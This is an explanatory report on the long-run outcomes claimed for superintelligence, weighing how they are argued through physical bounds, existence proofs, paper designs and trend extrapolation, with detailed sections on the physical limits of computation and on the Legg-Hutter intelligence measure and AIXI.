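# Superintelligence and the posthuman future: which long-run outcomes are plausible and how they are argued for

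## What is claimed about the far future, and four ways of arguing for it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform even large organisations of human experts at virtually every task. Some philosophers, engineers and AI researchers argue that such a system would bring technology close to its physical limits. People, or whatever succeeds them, could then stop ageing, run minds on computers, capture most of the Sun's light and settle other galaxies. Much of the vocabulary for these claims comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about them long before today's AI systems existed.

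AI laboratories now discuss such outcomes because many of the largest aim to build human-level AI within about a decade. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that this goal was "far-fetched speculation" ten years ago, and they do not rule out that progress will keep accelerating after it is reached. They point to AI systems that already write hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. This is very expensive, but they expect the cost to fall steeply.

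### Definitions

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Present models already surpass people in many respects, so the first AGI would be superhuman at many tasks.

They set a far higher bar for superintelligence. The system must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts in almost all fields of human activity, which excludes a program such as AlphaGo, superhuman at one board game and useless elsewhere. They imagine tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than that group and finish perhaps ten times sooner, doing the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of years of expert labour in one year. It might consist of millions of copies of one program working in parallel.

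*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) defines superintelligence differently, as something that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities and is also "capable of bringing about revolutionary technological and economic advances". This definition assumes that superintelligence would transform technology. The DeepMind definition mentions only performance relative to people, so the claim that great intelligence would lead to great technology still needs support. This report uses the DeepMind definition from here on because it is better for weighing the claims.

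Bostrom and colleagues define technological maturity as the state in which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. The definition concerns only what a civilisation is able to do, so a mature civilisation might leave most of its abilities unused.

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general central capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. He names three general central capacities: healthspan (the ability to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition, and emotion (the ability to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people). Some people already remain healthy and productive until 70, so a person would become posthuman through healthspan only by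 remaining healthy and productive to a far greater age. The definition does not require a machine body or a computer. It also does not imply that a posthuman life is a good one, and Bostrom allows that some would be wretched.

### The capabilities on the list

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence would probably develop, and quickly, any technology that people can now foresee. His list has eight entries:

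- very powerful computers
- weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely
- space travel, including probes that reproduce themselves
- the elimination of ageing and disease
- fine control of mood, emotion and motivation
- uploading, which means scanning a brain and running the same mind on a computer
- the revival of people whose bodies were frozen after death
- fully realistic virtual reality

Bostrom introduces all eight entries on the list as applications of one technology, mature molecular manufacturing, which would build products by placing molecules exactly. If that technology proved impossible, or much weaker than he supposed, each entry would have to be achieved another way. Faster computers and better medicine are plainly coming by ordinary means, but it is hard to see how else frozen bodies could be revived.

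Later writers have kept most of these entries and added to them. Bostrom and colleagues describe an outer realm of growth, in which self-replicating spacecraft open up astronomical resources, and an inner realm of better health, longer life and greater well-being. They think lifespans free of biological ageing and local accidents would plausibly follow soon after superintelligence. They say that they assume, and have not tried to prove, that superintelligence will arrive this century and have several of the consequences they describe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity, list similarly advanced technologies in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a supplement to their book on the subject: artificial ribosomes (the molecular machines in cells that assemble proteins), hydrogen extracted from stars for fuel, and computers powered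 by a star's output. Optimists and pessimists about AI therefore largely agree on what would be technically possible, but differ over who would control it and what would happen to people. On the hopeful side, Bostrom (2024) asks in *Deep Utopia* what would give life meaning once nobody's work was needed.

### The completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a general reason to expect everything on the list, not just a few entries. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. "Possible" here means consistent with physical law and with the materials that exist.

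Bostrom illustrates the idea with a large box being filled with sand, where the box stands for all obtainable capabilities and the sand for research effort. The way one pours decides where the sand piles up first, but anyone who keeps pouring will fill the box. He argues that a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as instruments and scientific understanding improve for other reasons, until a tiny effort is enough to complete it, or else researchers reach the same capability by an indirect route. The analogy makes the conjecture seem a little stronger than it is, because sand slides into gaps unaided, while research fills a gap only when somebody wants to fill it or when progress elsewhere has made it very easy to fill.

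Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued in other fields. Superintelligence would make the first less likely, because it might solve problems that human researchers can't, but it would not rule it out. The second could happen if an AI or a government with firm control over research kept a technology from being developed for as long as it chose.

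A further condition is that development does not effectively stop. Extinction would stop it, and a very stable political system that used surveillance to prevent change might do so too. Bostrom argues that a civilisation is unlikely to remain near its present level for very long. Suppose that in each century there is a chance *p* that civilisation leaves its present range, either upward into a posthuman condition or downward into extinction. The chance that it is still within the range after *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, that is about 0.7 per cent after 50,000 years. The present condition can last indefinitely only if *p* falls towards zero fast enough, which a self-preserving political order might achieve. The calculation does not show that the upward exit is more likely than the downward one, and the cumulative chance of extinction also rises with time.

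The conjecture implies nothing about dates. Even if it is true and its condition is met, the capabilities could be obtained in ten years or in ten million. Bostrom also says explicitly that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in any particular way, or at all.

### Four forms of argument

Behind the particular entries lie four kinds of argument, often several at once for the same entry.

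One way is to argue from the bounds set by physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, so a spacecraft bound for the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, will need at least 2.5 million years by clocks on Earth, no matter who builds it or how intelligent they are. A bound is therefore the most secure claim anyone can make about far-future technology, but it only rules things out and gives no information about how close a real machine can come to the limit. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, hold that a superintelligence would run close to the physical limits, and that this is "an easier call" than which technologies it would use. They may be right, but the limits themselves do not support the prediction, which needs something like the completion conjecture as a further premise.

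Genewein and colleagues are more reserved on this point. They set out the known limits on any superintelligence, from the speed of light to theorems on what no computer can calculate, but warn that these limits "do not easily allow for making predictions" about particular feats, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. They say that even progress far beyond AGI would not make these feats certain, nor would it guarantee nanobots that reshape matter at will or structures that enclose a star. A feat may break no listed law and still be out of reach, because finite space and energy do not allow every logically possible arrangement of matter to be produced. Their caution applies equally to confident claims that such feats are impossible.

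An existence proof argues that something is possible because an instance of it already exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the human brain in this way. They report that, on some measures, language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a brain performs by adulthood. If that is right, physics permits a learning system about 100,000 times more efficient than those models. The brain is strong evidence that this level of efficiency is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that the upper bound on efficiency lies far beyond the brain, which may be correct but can't be proved by the brain's example.

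The same restriction affects much of Bostrom's list. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can assemble proteins in a watery cell, but not that such machines could build an engine part out of diamond. Posthuman capacities are by definition beyond anything a present human can reach, so no living person can serve as the example. An existence proof also doesn't show how to make the thing. Evolution took some 1.8 billion years, by Bostrom's dates, to get from simple cells to cells with a nucleus, and it left no record of the steps.

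Where nature offers no instance, an engineer can still produce a paper design. Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing molecular manufacturing, calls this exploratory engineering, and Bostrom uses another of Drexler's names for it, "theoretical applied science". The method is to describe a machine that nobody can yet build and to work out from established physics, by calculation or computer simulation, whether it would function. Drexler's favourite precedent, which he describes in a piece for the Oxford Martin School, is spaceflight. Early in the twentieth century a careful reader of physics could already tell that rockets would be able to leave the Earth. The central calculation is short:

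speed gained = exhaust speed × ln (mass of the fuelled rocket ÷ mass of the empty rocket)

Reaching orbit takes roughly 9 kilometres a second, about twice the exhaust speed of a rocket that burns hydrogen and oxygen. The fuelled rocket must therefore weigh about *e*², or 7.4, times as much as the empty one. That ratio is demanding but clearly not impossible, and anyone could have worked it out decades before Sputnik.

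A sound paper design is more useful than a bound because it describes a specific machine whose parts can each be criticized. Its weakness is that the designer may leave out a friction, a side reaction or a source of error that will appear when the machine is built. Spaceflight is also a precedent chosen in hindsight from among the designs that worked. And a design for the finished machine may not explain what tools are needed to make the first one, which Bostrom calls the bootstrap problem. Drexler's designs for atomically precise manufacturing show how long such questions can stay open. Bostrom, though sympathetic, conceded in 2009 that they had produced no consensus on feasibility. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy likewise found little agreement on whether the technology could work, or how and when it could be developed.

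Trend extrapolation is the only one of the four that yields dates. In an example from Genewein and colleagues, each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying these gains (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. Ten more years of this growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

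Over ten years, the result depends heavily on the growth rate. Fivefold growth a year gives a factor of about 10 million, a thousand times less than tenfold growth would. Fivefold is not a pessimistic figure, since it is roughly what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect for effective *training* compute over the coming decade, as power supplies and other limits begin to bind. A past trend doesn't show when growth will change. The forecast also depends on which trend is extrapolated. Ray Kurzweil extrapolated fast-growing fields such as computing and biotechnology, with doubling times of a couple of years, and arrived at a technological "singularity" around 2045. Bostrom objected that these fields were hand-picked. The world economy, which reflects all technologies in proportion to their economic importance, doubles about every 20 years.

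The larger gap is between what the graphs measure, which is computing power or research effort, and the feat in question, such as settling a galaxy. No one has a data series for progress towards that feat, so a further argument has to connect the two. MacAskill and Moorhouse attempt one. They estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, and they think growth on that scale is likely once AI matches human researchers. Even if they are right, nobody knows whether reaching technological maturity would take one century of progress at the recent rate or fifty.

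### Three questions for every case

Popular accounts tend to merge three questions that each claim raises: whether what it describes is physically possible, whether anyone could build it and how soon, and whether anyone would choose it.

Supersonic passenger flight shows why these questions need separate answers. The laws of physics allowed it in 1900, but nobody could build the aircraft. Airlines offered it from 1976 to 2003, then gave it up, mainly because of its cost and the small number of passengers, although engineers still knew how to build the aircraft.

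Each of the four forms of argument addresses only some of these questions. Bounds, existence proofs and paper designs all concern physical possibility. A paper design that includes a path from present tools is also some evidence that people could build the machine. Trends are evidence about timing. None of the four is evidence about what will be chosen, which depends on what people, institutions or AI systems will want and who will be able to decide.

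Bostrom drew similar distinctions among objections to posthumanity. The most basic objection is that "It can't be done". The next is that the attempt would be too difficult, risky or expensive. The others grant that it could succeed but argue that the results would be bad for society, that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, or that such lives might be good but not good for us to enter. His first heading covers both the impossible and the merely infeasible, which are worth separating here because evidence can settle one question without settling the other.

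The number of people who must choose an outcome for it to happen also varies. An end to ageing would alter society only if many people took the treatment. Settling other galaxies might need just one group able and willing to send out self-replicating spacecraft, unless others could stop it.

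## Computers at the limits of physics

Physicists have worked out the limits of computing in more detail than those of most other technologies. These limits matter for many of the other claims, because a superintelligence and an uploaded mind would both run on computers.

### The Landauer limit

A computer that erases one bit of information must give off an amount of heat of at least

*kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this minimum in 1961. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, it comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

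Erasing a bit produces heat because, under the basic laws of motion, two different starting states never lead to the same final state. Erasure sets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the old value must survive somewhere else, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. If it survives in another bit, the computer has only moved the information. Otherwise it passes into the random motion of molecules and raises their entropy. Entropy is *k* times the natural logarithm of the number of states a system might be in, so reducing a bit from two possible states to one removes *k* ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which at temperature *T* means absorbing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

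The limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output knows the input. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible input pairs, so nobody can tell from a 0 which pair produced it.

Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far today's chips are from the limit by counting the bits erased in each arithmetic operation. At the limit, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation on two 8-bit numbers returns one 8-bit number, so it erases 8 bits, and Forethought allows a couple more for intermediate steps. At ten erasures per operation, one joule could power 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Current chips manage about 10¹³ per joule, so the limit is roughly three million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

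Ten erasures per operation is a generous assumption, because it would require logic gates that mostly don't erase anything. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers has several hundred gates, most of which lose information every time they operate. If engineers kept that design but brought each gate down to the Landauer limit, a multiplication might erase 300 bits, and the gap would shrink to about 5 orders of magnitude.

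Reliability is a further difficulty. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, give the probability that heat flips a stored bit as proportional to *e*^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the energy barrier between 0 and 1. With a barrier of *kT* ln 2, this factor is one half, which is far too high for reliable memory. Reducing it to one in 10¹⁵ requires a barrier about 50 times as high. A chip that dissipated the barrier energy at every switch would therefore use about 50 times the energy set by the limit.

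Forethought cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch that present chip technology has room for a 200-fold improvement, a little over 2 of the 6.5 orders of magnitude. Each new manufacturing process brings a much smaller gain. In *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, Lee (2026) reported that IBM's new "sub-1 nanometre" process (the name marks a generation of chips, not the size of their parts) was up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than the company's "2-nanometre" process of 2021. Closing the whole gap would take 28 gains of that size. Better chip design also saves energy, but shrinking transistors will clearly not close the gap alone.

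A colder computer has a lower Landauer limit, but the work needed to cool it cancels the saving. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that operates at −269 °C, about 4 kelvins, and switches using an estimated five times the limit for that temperature. That limit is about a seventieth of its room-temperature value. But even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvins to room temperature, so the total energy used is about five times the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators need more. The result is still important evidence that a physical device can work within a factor of ten of the limit.

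### Computing without erasing

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation without erasing its intermediate results. It keeps them all, copies out the answer, and then runs its steps backwards until the working memory is blank again. Each step must be reversible, meaning that each output corresponds to exactly one input. One suitable component is the Toffoli gate, which passes two of its three inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if those two are both 1. If the third input is 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two. Because those two are still present, applying the gate a second time restores the original inputs.

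Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit in principle, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that a computer must still use *kT* ln 2 of energy for every blank bit of new memory and for every error it corrects, because correcting an error means discarding the wrong value.

Running faster also uses more energy. Most of the practical work uses adiabatic circuits, which raise and lower their voltages gradually and return most of the energy to the power supply. *RENESIS (2026)*, which describes software for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, gives energy loss per operation as roughly proportional to speed. A circuit running ten times more slowly loses about a tenth as much energy per operation, but doing the same work in the same time takes ten times as many circuits. Reversible circuits also need extra lines, produce unwanted outputs, and use steps to undo earlier ones.

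Running ever more slowly doesn't bring the cost to zero. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, note that the loss from pushing a computation forward, a kind of friction, falls in proportion to the time *t* spent on each operation. If errors arrive at a steady rate, the cost of correcting them rises with *t*. The total per operation then has the form

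*a*/*t* + *bt*

which is smallest when *t* = √(*a*/*b*), where it equals 2√(*ab*). Below that value, the designer has to reduce the friction or the error rate itself. Nobody knows how small *a* and *b* can become in a large machine, so reversible computing has no agreed ceiling to set beside Forethought's 3 × 10¹⁹.

Working prototypes are far from testing that ceiling. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis attributes this to the inductor, the component that stores the recovered energy between cycles. A reversible chip takes in as much energy as an ordinary one and saves energy by recovering it about a billion times a second, so an inductor that loses a little each time soon cancels the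 saving. He proposes using a superconducting inductor instead. He calculates that one layer of the material would be enough for a small quantum-computer control chip that dissipates at most 165 milliwatts, while a leading AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

The start-up Vaire has come closest to a commercial product. In May 2025 Fortune reported its claim, which no outsider had yet verified, that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations (Kahn, 2025). That August its Ice River chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the logic on its first chip simple, using only shift registers and adders. In September 2026 *Chips mit recycelter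 Energie* (2026), in the German magazine t3n, still described a promising component that needed further demonstrations. Ice River's 30 per cent saving, a factor of 1.4, confirms that energy recovery works on a chip, but it is weak evidence that engineers will soon cut energy use by factors of thousands.

### Forethought's ledger

The energy efficiency of chips is one part of a larger estimate of how much effective compute could grow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use this estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* to judge how far AI systems could advance by improving AI.

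| Source of growth | Room left (orders of magnitude) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | 12 |
| Better chip technology | about 6 | 18 |
| More chips, using solar power on Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| More chips, using the Sun's whole output | about 9 more | 32 |

The entries for chip production come from simple multiplication. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, a share that could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply around 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. Together these increases give a factor of 300,000. Collecting all of the Sun's light would add another factor of a billion, if anyone could build the collectors. Forethought rounds both the chip entry and the Earth entry down by half an order of magnitude, so its hardware total is slightly low on its own assumptions.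 These figures are upper limits. The note deliberately leaves out regulation and other human constraints, which could stop growth much earlier.

The software entry is the largest apart from the full solar total, and also the weakest. Forethought starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, based on a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years. It then guesses that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations to train, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Forethought made this guess in March 2025, before any model of that name existed. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software would have room to improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

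Any error in the guess changes the result by the same factor. If a model as capable as a top human expert needed only 10²⁷ operations, the room for improvement would fall by 2 orders of magnitude, and if it needed 10³¹, it would grow by 2. The result depends just as much on the figure for the brain, and estimates of how much computation a brain performs differ by several orders of magnitude.

The comparison is open to dispute. A large language model learns many languages and some of the contents of thousands of professions, while a person learns a few languages and perhaps one profession. Counting all of that knowledge would make the model look less wasteful. A child also begins with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the figure of 10²⁴ leaves out the computation evolution required. This second objection has limited force, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of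 information, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. A good learning method also has to be discovered only once, although someone still has to discover it.

No known system shows that the remaining 7 orders of magnitude are achievable. Forethought argues that better teaching material could improve on human education, which gives little time to focused study, and that better algorithms could improve on the brain, which evolution produced by blind search under biological constraints. It uses an estimate from earlier work by Davidson and Houlden that these gains are worth 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding the first 5 gives a range of 9 to 15, and the ledger uses the midpoint, 12. Davidson and colleagues describe this part as having "very wide uncertainty", and their paper gives 12 in the body but 13 in the summary.

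Some of this extra room probably exists, since it would be surprising if evolution had found the best possible learner. If we count only what the brain demonstrates, software contributes 5 orders of magnitude, and the total is 16 with solar power on Earth or 25 with all of the Sun's output. Both totals are still enormous, so the conclusion that computing is far from its limits doesn't depend on the software estimate, though the claim that software *alone* could advance AI very far does. The totals don't measure how much ability the additional effective compute would bring.

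A gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 15 to 25 years if algorithmic efficiency kept growing threefold to sixfold a year, the range Genewein and colleagues report. They also warn that growth in finite systems usually slows long before it reaches a hard limit, so the gain could take much longer, or progress could stall partway.

### The fastest possible kilogram

The Landauer limit depends on temperature and on how much a computer erases. Lloyd looked for a limit that no design could avoid, and found one in quantum mechanics. A system with average energy *E* needs a time of at least π*ħ*/2*E* to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The number of operations per second can therefore be no more than

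2*E*/π*ħ*

The most energy a kilogram of matter can supply is *E* = *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't change this total, because each one has less energy and runs proportionately more slowly.

Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit of *mc*²/*h*, about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for a kilogram, where *h* is the ordinary Planck constant. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd used a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which gives a figure four times higher.

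Nobody could use such a machine. To use all of its energy for computing, the kilogram would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 590 million kelvins, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It could remove errors only by radiating them away, and to avoid overheating it would have to make fewer than one error in every 10¹⁰ operations. Even then, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power of the Sun, would have to pass through a one-litre box.

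Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more informative. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored a bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the limit set by the electrical forces that hold matter together, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. This too would require almost perfect reversibility. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Getting data in and out would also be slow, since reading 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits a second would take thousands of years.

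Memory has its own bound, due to the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2)

bits. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere this comes to about 10⁴² bits, far above Lloyd's own estimate of 2 × 10³¹ for the same kilogram turned into radiation. Only a black hole reaches the bound exactly. A one-kilogram black hole would hold about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and evaporate in some 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

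These bounds are so far beyond any known design that they barely help with forecasting. At Forethought's figure of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, the Sun's entire output would support about 10⁴⁶ operations a second. Lloyd's bound for a single kilogram is more than ten thousand times higher.

### The total for the whole future

Given unlimited time and energy, even a slow computer could do any finite amount of work. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman argue that the accelerating expansion of the universe rules out these conditions. Galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, recede so fast that no signal can ever pass between them and us.

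One estimate assumes that a civilisation sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Radiation sent from more than halfway to the cosmic horizon would never arrive, so the civilisation can use only one eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion of the universe stretches the returning light, which reduces its energy by another factor of eight on average. After a correction for the matter now present, the civilisation could collect about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

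The accelerating expansion also sets a lowest natural temperature, about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, because the horizon gives off faint radiation. Dividing the energy by *kT* ln 2 at that temperature shows that at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits can be processed over the whole future. Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't continue for more than 600 years. Doubling every 18 months for that long would multiply computing power by about 10¹²⁰. The bound assumes that the density of the dark energy driving the acceleration stays constant. If it grows with time, the limit becomes much tighter.

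### Waiting for a colder universe

Since the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, the same amount of energy appears to allow more computation later, as the universe cools. The background temperature of space is now about 3 kelvins. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will reach its lowest natural value in about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The mass-energy of the Earth could then power more computation than that of the whole observable universe could now.

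They offer this as a possible explanation for why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may have gathered their resources early and be aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season. The hypothesis requires such civilisations to coordinate well, defend what they hold and leave few visible traces. They also recognise that waiting for the very end might be pointless, because after about 270 billion years, when the universe has cooled to 10⁻⁸ kelvins, quantum effects rather than heat would set the error rate. Stopping there would reduce the gain from 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10⁸.

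Bennett and colleagues reply that the argument puts the entropy in the wrong place. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer must get rid of its entropy by sending heat into the cosmic background. But the universe is full of matter that is out of equilibrium and can absorb entropy now. Take two bodies at different temperatures. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and put the entropy into the colder one, until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits that can be erased is

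(*S*max − *S*)/(*k* ln 2)

where *S* is the entropy the bodies have at the start and *S*max is the most they can have with the same total energy. The temperature of distant space doesn't appear in the formula, so waiting for it to fall gains nothing.

On this account, waiting helps only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to equilibrium. Until then it has a reason to hurry, because uncontrolled matter such as a burning star is using up its capacity to absorb entropy without doing computation. The reply uses a simplified model without real cosmology and acknowledges that some conclusions might change in a realistic one. Even so, it removes the main reason for aliens to be asleep today. The two papers agree that a civilisation wanting as much computation as possible would first try to control a great deal of matter.

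### Physics not yet discovered

All these limits assume that present physics is correct. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2026) argues that quantum theory may be incomplete, and that a deeper theory could allow much more powerful computers. He gives three reasons to look for such a theory: physicists disagree about what happens in a quantum measurement, they have no evidence that gravity obeys quantum theory, and they can't yet explain consciousness.

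The gain would come from needing fewer steps, even if each step used as much energy as before. Some problems have answers that are easy to check but apparently very hard to find, such as a route through hundreds of cities that stays within a given distance. In certain modified versions of quantum theory, a perfect computer could find such answers almost as easily as it checks them. Kent thinks the infinite precision this requires is unlikely to be available, but that a smaller improvement over quantum computers is not so implausible.

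He gives a 4 per cent probability that new kinds of measurement would in theory allow much more powerful computing, and a 12 per cent probability that new laws connected with consciousness would. For the medium term, he puts each at 1 per cent. He argues that people should make any such discovery before AI systems do, while they can still influence how AI develops, and that even probabilities a thousand times smaller could justify the research. This last claim depends on how much weight a tiny chance of an enormous effect deserves, which he leaves open.

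The probabilities are Kent's personal judgements, and he expects many readers to find them high. They rest partly on his views about consciousness, which other physicists reject. He has also bet his colleague Renato Renner that physics will go beyond the standard theory of quantum measurement by 2040. Kent gives Renner one case of wine if he loses and receives a hundred if he wins, so the bet favours him if the chance of winning is above about 1 per cent.

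## What greater intelligence could and could not achieve

Even a superintelligence with all the computing power that physics allows would fail at some tasks. The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence is precise, but it helps only a little in working out which ones.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared definitions from psychology and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that chooses actions. After each action the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the rewards in any one environment can never add up to more than 1. A game of guessing coin tosses fits this scheme, and so does almost any other test or problem. The score of an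 agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

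Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), however, rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

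An agent scores highly on this measure by doing well across many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would beat it, since it learns a little in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would score, but they suggest that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because human brains specialise in handling input from human senses.

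### AIXI, the agent with the top score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises the score, which he called AIXI. AIXI initially treats every computable environment as a possible description of its world and assigns simpler ones higher probability. After each observation it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then considers every course of action open to it and takes the first step of the one with the highest expected reward. It explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase its later reward.

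By definition, no agent earns a higher *average* reward than AIXI under these weights, but many do better in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start out knowing nothing about roads. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, reply that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data as its rival. They accept that a specialised program might still outperform it on a narrow set of tasks.

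A deeper problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a language that makes AIXI start with a probability close to 1 that any departure from some fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the routine as long as it expects even a small reward from it, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. This AIXI can score close to the minimum under the weights of another language. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" unless someone finds a natural choice of language. Their languages are contrived, but the result means that no proof singles out one agent as the most intelligent under every reasonable set of weights.

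No computer could run AIXI either. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that no finite computation can even approximate it, partly because no program can always tell whether two actions have exactly equal value. For a version that accepts a nearly optimal action, a program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles close to the right one, but nobody can tell when it has.

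Hutter also designed a version with limits on time and program length, described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Its computing time doubles with every bit added to the permitted length. At 400 bits, the equivalent of about 50 letters of plain text, it would have about 2⁴⁰⁰ programs to try, or 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. That is more than the number of bits that Krauss and Starkman think any civilisation could ever process. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) makes the idea practical by considering a much smaller class of possible worlds, but this gives up the universality that made AIXI interesting.

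AIXI therefore marks the top of a scale without showing how close a real machine could come to it. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. But engineers can calculate the efficiency limit that thermodynamics sets, whereas the Legg-Hutter score of any real system is incomputable.

### What no intelligence can avoid

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on any superintelligence: physics, real time, physical manipulation, ignorance, complexity theory and logic. The physical limits are bounds on speed, energy and memory, including the Landauer limit.

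Experiments can be slow because cells divide and crops grow at their own pace. A simulation can replace an experiment only if it is accurate enough, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that simulations of weather, organisms, economies or societies would be. Building something also takes time, energy and materials, even when the design is perfect.
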